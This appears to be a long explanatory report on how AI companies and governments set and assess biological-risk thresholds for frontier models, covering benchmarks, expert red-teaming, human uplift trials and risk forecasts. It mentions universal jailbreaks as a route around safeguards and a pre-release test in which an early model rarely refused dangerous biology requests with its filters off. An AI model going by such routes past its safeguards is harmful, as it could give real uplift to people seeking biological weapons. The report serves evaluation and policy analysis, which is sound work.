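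Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a "tracked capability level" for models that give the same actors enough help to cause significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) had narrowed its critical levels to the threats it thought needed the strictest governance, so the tracked level probably covers the less serious threats that this left out.

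| Threshold | Who is helped | Towards what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Known threats | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Novel threats; known ones too if the model works alone | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known types of weapon | ASL-3 protections or better |
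| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams that lack a rare specialist | Novel weapons | Equal or stronger protections over more uses |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Significant harm | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe harm | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google's internal reviewers have to accept one before the company releases a model at the critical level.

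Google also uses "alert thresholds", which are older than the tracked level and easy to confuse with it. Unlike the tracked level, which describes a less severe kind of harm, an alert threshold marks the point at which a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk seems acceptable, Google may raise the alert threshold.

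### Who is helped, and compared with what?

OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same structure. A model falls in the lower class if it can help less skilled people create known threats, and in the higher class if it can help experts create new ones. This follows Sandbrink's distinction between lowering barriers and raising the ceiling of harm, although both companies apply it to a single model instead of two kinds of AI system.

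Two classes do not cover every case. A model might help a trained team work faster on a known pathogen, which is neither help for a novice nor help with something new. Or it might help a novice towards something new, which would presumably require a model that had crossed both thresholds. Google avoids this problem by leaving novelty out of its definition and considering how much harm the help would lead to, but it then has to estimate that harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's estimates as highly uncertain because historical evidence is so limited, and the company used them mainly to decide which scenarios to examine first.

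The thresholds also depend on what the model's help is compared with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines matter because small gains between successive models can add up. Suppose that 20% of novices can complete some harmless test task without AI, and that each of five successive models raises the figure by five percentage points. The fifth model then provides 25 points of uplift over the original baseline but only five over the fourth model. A company that always used the previous model as its baseline might never record a worrying result.

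However, all three companies can still consider rivals' models when they decide how to respond to a classification. Google considers whether rivals have released equally capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve any risk assessment that relies heavily on this kind of argument. The reasoning is sound for a single company, since withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the one with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them.

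The lower class also covers serious dangers. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its worry at this level was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, most likely through a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works for nearly any request. At the higher level, the worry is that a small number of capable groups might try to steal the model. Anthropic therefore recommends that the whole industry protect CB-2 models at roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers, but it does not promise to do this alone. Google recommends a lower level of security for its critical threshold because it considers the groups that would gain most from the model unlikely to be skilled at stealing it.

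### Why the companies' order differs from the 2018 ranking

The companies rank new threats above known ones, while the National Academies committee ranked re-creating known viruses well above creating new pathogens. Both regard known threats as easier to produce, so the opposite rankings do not reflect a disagreement about the biology.

The companies' order differs from the committee's because they were answering different questions. The committee's ranking depended heavily on what was feasible at the time. A company's threshold sets how strong the safeguards should be if a model could provide a given kind of help. If the model can provide it, feasibility is no longer in doubt, at least for the part of the work that the model can do. The ranking then depends mainly on how severe the harm could be, and a new pathogen against which nobody has a vaccine could be worse than a familiar one. Pannu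 and colleagues also put severity first.

Neither ranking can replace the other. An official who used the companies' classes to allocate next year's biodefence budget might concentrate on new pathogens and neglect the known threats that more people could attempt. A company that used the 2018 ranking to design safeguards might let experts ask about new pathogens because the committee had called them a lower concern, although the committee made that judgment when no AI model could help with them.

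### Where the current models stand

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, reports that Anthropic decided they did not cross CB-2. It had reached the same decision in September about Mythos 5.1, which it judged to have CB-1 capabilities. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The classification therefore applies to the underlying model, whichever version a user can access.

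OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. It rated both High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities, so a model that has reached High still undergoes new tests. OpenAI also rated both models Critical for cybersecurity but released them with safeguards, so a Critical rating in biology would not necessarily prevent a model's release.

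*BioTIER* summarises classifications of Google models older than Gemini 4. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also stayed below the critical level. Google took precautions with both. These results cannot be applied to Gemini 4, because a more capable model could have reached a level that its predecessors did not, and because Google introduced the tracked level only after releasing Gemini 3 Pro.

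To reach OpenAI's High level, a model must give novices meaningful help, while Google's critical level requires help that raises expected harm to a severe scale. The same model could meet the first definition but not the second, so the companies' different classifications do not show that Google's models are less capable in biology than OpenAI's.

The companies have also become less confident in their decisions about the higher class. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but that this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it.

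### Applying safeguards when in doubt

Companies sometimes make a precautionary classification, in which they apply the safeguards for a class because they cannot rule out that a model belongs there. Anthropic was the first to do this for biology, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, then called CBRN-3, but it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

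OpenAI did much the same two months later. It had said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published in June 2025, that it expected its upcoming models to reach High. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High, and in August it did the same with GPT-5. In both cases it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It has since extended the approach to cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a new model.

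The case for precaution depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model without safeguards than to put unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, that releasing it without safeguards would do 100 units of expected harm if it has, and that fully effective safeguards would do 5 units of harm to legitimate users. The safeguards would prevent 10 units of expected harm, so they are worth having. If the chance were only 3%, they would prevent 3 units and do more harm than they prevented. A company could say "we cannot rule it out" in either case. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore classify a model differently because one tolerates more doubt, and outsiders could not tell this from the label.

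Precaution also makes the labels less informative. A High rating may mean that a company has shown its model helps novices, or only that its tests were too weak to rule this out. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to pay for the difficult trials that would settle the question. This approach suits companies that run their models on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add a classifier to copies that other people have already downloaded, so it would have to settle the question before release.

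In 2026 Anthropic applied extra safeguards even though it had judged that a threshold had not been crossed. It blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, as described in its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and narrowed the restrictions in August. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, a commentary on this decision, argues that many decisions now fall in the grey area below a threshold. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. This would give companies a stated reason for measures they already take. It would also create more boundaries to argue about, when evaluators have already had trouble with the existing two.

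### What governments ask for

The European Union has the most developed requirements. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, over 3,000 times as many as AlphaFold 2 needed. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The duties are binding, and from August 2026 the Commission can enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

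The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. Usually, it must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model. Exceptions include cases where a similar model has already proved safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator.

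The EU's code in effect requires companies to have thresholds, but it does not specify where the biological tiers should lie. OpenAI could keep its High and Critical tiers, and Google its critical level, as long as each could justify its choice. The EU has still influenced the companies' documents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 covers the same four risks as the code.

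The United States has no broad federal law on AI. In California, a 2025 law known as SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk partly as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for much larger events, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the legal definition in a separate document. An incident could therefore be catastrophic under Californian law but much smaller than the events Anthropic's policy is mainly meant to prevent.

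A US executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the government's criteria for biology, if it has any, with the companies' thresholds.

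Government institutes in the UK and the US test models, but neither has the power to approve or block one. In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute and the American institute now called CAISI published the results of a joint test of a Claude model that covered biological capabilities. In 2025 the British institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and both institutes looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. The institutes have expertise that few private testers can match and no commercial interest in the result. However, they depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and the companies decide which class a model belongs to.

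### Companies grading their own models

The most common criticism of these thresholds is that the companies write them, test their own models against them and decide whether a model has crossed one, while earning money from the models they release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and at Google, an internal governance body reviews the remaining risk.

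Vague wording gives companies more room to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, pointed out that OpenAI's High level does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether nearly any capable model meets it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, concluded that the company's decision on CB-2 rested mostly on exercises in which human participants and graders found the model's judgment and advice lacking. The assessment called for more third-party evaluation.

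Companies can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. In May 2025, eight days before first releasing a model under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that jailbreaks were more likely to lead to widespread misuse. The explanation is plausible, but because of the timing, Anthropic did not have to meet the stricter version.

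Anthropic revised its higher biological threshold, CB-2, in May 2026, and the new definition is probably harder to meet. In March 2025 the company had defined the threshold as the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Now a model has to be able to replace a rare specialist. Anthropic (2026) described the revision as a way "to better track the threat model of concern", and there is a good argument for it, since a model that only saves experts time may not change what they can achieve. But a model could speed up a state programme considerably without being able to replace its best scientist. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of CB-2. That description is uncomfortably close to the 2025 wording, though it does not prove that the model would have crossed the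 earlier threshold, which concerned state programmes in particular.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors can show that their own safety measures are strong. These promises depend on a different threshold, for AI that automates AI research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger them.

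The companies respond in several ways to the criticism that they assess their own compliance. They argue that thresholds written years in advance will contain mistakes, and that correcting them openly is better than enforcing them rigidly. Anthropic (2026) said it had rewritten its policy to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It publishes a log of every revision, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. Companies have also classified models as a precaution, accepting costs and annoying customers without proof that they had to, which is further evidence in their favour.

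Outside testing has also led to at least one improvement. SecureBio, the organisation behind *BioTIER*, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version rarely refused one category of dangerous request when its external filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. The filtered versions had refused these requests throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection. OpenAI itself decided to leave the model at High, which is consistent with SecureBio's finding of no distinct step up in biological capability.

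These answers do more to show good faith than to remove the conflict of interest. A public log lets critics see that a threshold has moved but gives them no way to prevent it. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge it themselves. Crossing CB-2 would not trigger this requirement, although the trust that oversees the company could ask for a review. A third party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusion.

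Developers now assess their own models, but Anthropic says in its policy that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough. In June 2026, the company proposed that governments require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a public agency. Congress has not passed such a law.

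## What evidence places a model above or below a threshold?

A company or outside body deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can use five main kinds of evidence: tests of knowledge, tests of practical troubleshooting, tasks that the model carries out as an agent, judgments by experts who probe the model, and controlled trials with people. These are listed from the furthest from real laboratory work to the closest. Anthropic combined automated tests, expert probing and two trials when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Trials with people cost more and take longer than automated tests, so most of what is known about a new model on its release day comes from automated tests.

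### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

A knowledge test usually consists of multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can run it on every new model in a few hours and compare the scores. One such test, WMDP-Bio, has expert-written questions on hazardous biological knowledge. According to *BioTIER*, many developers use it as a stand-in for the ability to assist misuse.

Tests of biology knowledge were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that lacks the knowledge a task requires probably can't help anyone much with it. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, not that it can help someone complete the task. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explained that companies used to cite scores below expert level to help rule out risk. Models now beat experts on most of the biology tests, so companies can no longer make that argument.

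Many of the questions have also become too easy to separate one model from another. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks no longer gave any information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. An average score can hide these gains. Suppose every recent model correctly answers the same 80 questions on a 100-question test, and a new model answers 15 of the remaining 20 where its predecessor answered 5. The overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, although the new model answers three times as many of the questions that still separate the models.

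Troubleshooting tests measure how well a person or model can work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and what to do about it. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover potentially dual-use methods but leave out explicitly hazardous material. A correct answer identifies every true statement in a list of four to ten, so random guessing would succeed at most 6% of the time. Experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI models and colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of these experts. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety document for the model.

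This result on a written test shows that a model can give specialists answers they would recognise as correct on problems they find hard. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry misuse through from start to finish. The questions are also already well phrased in technical language, whereas a beginner at a laboratory bench would first have to notice that something was wrong and work out what to ask.

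### Tasks at a computer

In an agent task, the model uses software to complete a piece of work, and evaluators check the product. This is harder than choosing an answer, because an early mistake can spoil the later steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have beaten the median expert on several kinds of task relevant to biosecurity. Claude Mythos Preview's average performance on a biological sequence modelling task exceeded that of three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists in machine learning and biology, but it did not consistently reach the level of the top tenth.

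Such results can establish that a model can do part of the digital work without a skilled operator. They provide little evidence about whether the digital product would work in a laboratory. Scores on these tests also approach the maximum as models improve. Anthropic's recent models all scored between 79% and 100% on one set of long virology tasks, which leaves little room to detect further progress.

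Other studies measure how much a person gains from having the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices either several leading AI models or the internet alone, with up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts. The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

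The gain is large enough to remain after that correction. However, only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, took the written tests, so the results depend heavily on how those ten worked. Another 47 people with scientific training did the longer computing tasks. On one of these tasks, AI made no clear difference (53% with it, 58% without), probably because everyone had received the most important research paper at the start.

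The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. So a model's own score can be a poor guide to what its users will achieve, even on tasks done entirely on a computer.

### What experts find when they probe a model

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, as an attacker might, and judge how much its answers would help. Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview this way gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale that ran to 4, and none gave it the top rating, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the same online summary.

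The experts' comments are probably more informative than the rating. According to *CB Threat Models*, also from that summary, the model favored complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. A multiple-choice test would probably miss these weaknesses because the test writers have already decided which options are worth considering. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited the lack of improvement on several such weaknesses as a reason to keep that model below the company's higher biological threshold.

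Red-teaming can also show that something is possible. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from examples of models' answers that the models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. If the answers were accurate, they show that the models had the relevant information, but not how many users would obtain it, understand it and succeed, or how many would have managed without AI. An expert who reads a model's answer may not notice gaps that a novice couldn't fill.

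### Trials that compare written plans

A controlled trial compares the work of people who have access to AI with the work of people who don't. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, and graders score the results without knowing who had access. Researchers can't ask participants to carry out an attack, so most early trials asked them to write a plan.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the first studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In 2023, Soice and colleagues observed small groups of students obtaining worrying information from chatbots, but had no comparison group. RAND's 2024 study, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, added one. Its 45 participants worked in 15 teams, some with only the internet and others with the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts rated how viable the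 teams' plans were, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If AI had made no difference at all, a gap at least as large would still have appeared in about 64% of such studies. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, and also found no significant uplift.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. Each group in Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people.

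Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study for Amazon of an unreleased model, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Its 527 participants worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, about 140 of them on biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned with the model from the start, some planned without it, and some planned without it and then used it to revise their work.

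Amazon's team defined "material" uplift in advance. At least one measure of plan quality had to improve by at least 10% of its scale, the improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and both conditions had to hold for people writing new plans and for people revising old ones. No biology result met this standard. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the biology plans that people wrote or revised with it, but good advice did not reliably produce better plans.

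A rule this strict makes "no material uplift" a weaker finding than "no uplift", because a model that improved every score by 8% of the scale would still be classed as giving no material uplift. However, the study did detect material uplift in the radiological scenarios, which is some evidence that its design could find an effect where one existed. Amazon then changed the model, and a repeat test found no uplift above the threshold.

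Anthropic's trials with Claude Mythos Preview used more skilled participants, PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise. In a trial on writing virology protocols, the group without AI averaged 0.27, and Mythos Preview working as an agent had the highest average, 0.68. Participants helped by Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those helped by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In a second trial, on a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. The models are evidently getting more helpful with plans, but the plans still have serious faults. Graders can only predict whether a plan would work, and one that looks sound to them might fail for reasons that appear only in a laboratory.

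### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which tested novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

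The team registered its main outcome before the trial began and its analysis plan before anyone knew who was in which group. The staff who judged the results did not know the group assignments either. These precautions prevent researchers from searching the data for a flattering result or scoring one group more generously.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
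| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, but nine successes in total are far too few to show whether AI helped or hurt. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

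Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems fair.

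The result for regular attenders is the only one in the table with a P-value below the usual 0.05 cut-off, and it needs some caution. Leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ in ways unrelated to AI. The trial also used one-sided tests for improvement only, and a test that allowed for harm as well would have given a higher P-value. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a related criticism of the word "uplift", which presupposes that AI helps, and recommends naming the system, the outcome, the people and the comparison instead.

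### How both results can be right

Within a year, the same generation of models outscored nearly all the expert virologists on a written test but did not clearly help novices in a laboratory. This difference probably has several causes.

Practical skill is the most familiar. A written answer can describe healthy cells, but recognising them takes practice. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people learning laboratory work gain a lot from watching someone do it.

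Novices may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the novices with AI access never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

A less obvious explanation is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The analysis looked closely at a planning step that required no manual skill. The original trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 12 of them completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main barrier. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started their last attempt with a workable plan. The success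 rate in the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Those 29 may have been more capable than the others, so the higher figure might not apply to everyone. Still, the finding changes what to expect from newer models. Better advice would not teach anyone to handle cells, but it would remove planning mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. As of November 2026 this had not been confirmed, and the newer trials with people had tested written plans.

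The last explanation is that the trial was too small to detect a real effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI doubles novices' chance of completing a task from 10% to 20%, and that a trial puts 20 people in each group. On average, two people would succeed without AI and four with it. Chance alone often produces a difference of two people, so the researchers could not rule it out. With the usual test (a one-sided exact test at the 5% level), they would detect the doubling only about 11% of the time and would otherwise report "no significant difference". To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 175 people in each group, which is more than the real trial had altogether.

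Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting many more people to succeed. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With 75 people per group, they would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of "no significant uplift" from this trial should therefore lower a reviewer's estimate of the probability of a very large effect much more than that of a moderate one.

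Larger and more frequent trials would help. METR, one of whose researchers co-wrote the paper on the trial, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and said developers launched four new leading models while it ran. METR proposed running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything useful, although a bad result would come too late for an open-weight model that had already been released.

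METR also pointed out that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define. The companies' higher thresholds concern help for experts attempting something new. The best trial evidence therefore covers novices and known threats, and decisions about whether a model has reached the higher thresholds still rely heavily on red-teaming and written plans.

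### The expert summaries, before and after

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that current language models and biological AI tools did "not pose an immediate risk" and that the available science did not support popular fears. Several of them worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral, but their criticisms of the early studies were sound. The samples were small, the methods were often poorly described, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies they compared. They also argued that an attacker would need more than information.

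The first half of that conclusion, that language models add nothing meaningful to what the internet offers, no longer holds for work on a computer. Novices with AI have since outscored experts on written tests, and biologists have written better protocols with it. The claim was too strong even in 2024, because a handful of small trials without significant results could not show that there was no effect, as the example above illustrates. Some of the review's doubts about biological tools are also out of date, now that AI has been used to design phage genomes.

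The warning about the rest of the process has held up much better. The laboratory trial found the kind of gap between information and execution that Peppin and colleagues had described, although part of that gap was due to bad advice.

The current expert summary is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from about 100 experts. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, summarises the report as finding that leading systems now match or exceed experts on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The report also notes the companies' precautionary safeguards. The commentary goes further than the report by treating the virology score as a sign that models can supply the hands-on knowledge that used to take years in a laboratory. A written test cannot establish that, and the commentary itself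 calls for laboratory studies of what people can do with AI.

The international report appeared about two weeks before Hong and colleagues published their results, so it could not take them into account. It does acknowledge that there are now robust real-world data on some emerging risks, such as AI-generated media, while researchers studying others still depend on modelling, theory and controlled studies. Biological misuse is plainly in the second group. Even the laboratory trial, which gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, did not test whether they could set one up, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

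## How do experts turn a capability into an estimate of risk?

To estimate the risk from a capability, analysts also have to judge how many people would try to cause harm, how often they would succeed in real conditions, how much damage a success would do, and how far defences would prevent or limit that damage. They need these judgements because even a perfect laboratory trial would not show how likely an attack is, and a class such as "High" provides even less information.

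These quantities multiply, so the same model can add very different amounts of risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people a year would attempt an attack, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that a success would kill 50,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year, and a model that doubled the chance of success would add another 500. If only one person a decade would try, the same model would add five deaths a year.

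Peppin and colleagues argued that a confident answer requires a sound account of how AI could lead to harm and a robust way to test it. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a formula that converts capabilities directly into risk would be desirable but is not feasible, because the links between them are too complex. Its method instead has experts make estimates individually and then discuss them. Two studies have used expert estimates to quantify biological risk.

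### What 68 forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the larger of the two panels, which had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how their answers would change if AI gained any of thirteen abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

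| Situation | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to re-create a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts expected safeguards to lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, not from 1.5%, although the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, mentions the 1.5% and the 0.4% close together. That would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added in that scenario, or about nine-tenths. The experts were assuming that leading models would be closed, so that nobody could download them, and protected against jailbreaks, and that the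 major economies would require DNA companies to screen both customers and orders. Developers still release capable open-weight models, so the 0.4% does not describe the present situation.

Since each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, the rise of 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, implies at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. This figure is an average. At 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 67 years, and in most years nobody would die in one.

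The calculation assumes that AI causes the whole increase, which the forecasts do not establish. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, the date in the institute's question, that would also suggest AI was advancing faster than the panel expected, and some of the extra risk might come from other abilities. The figure of 1,200 also counts only the minimum number of deaths for each epidemic. If the average epidemic killed a million people, the same rise would mean 12,000 expected deaths a year.

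Using the median instead of the average also affects the estimate. Suppose five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.3%, but their average is about 1.3%, mostly because of the 5% answer. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it also ignores how high that answer is, and an expected number of deaths should account for unlikely but very bad possibilities.

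### GovAI's six factors

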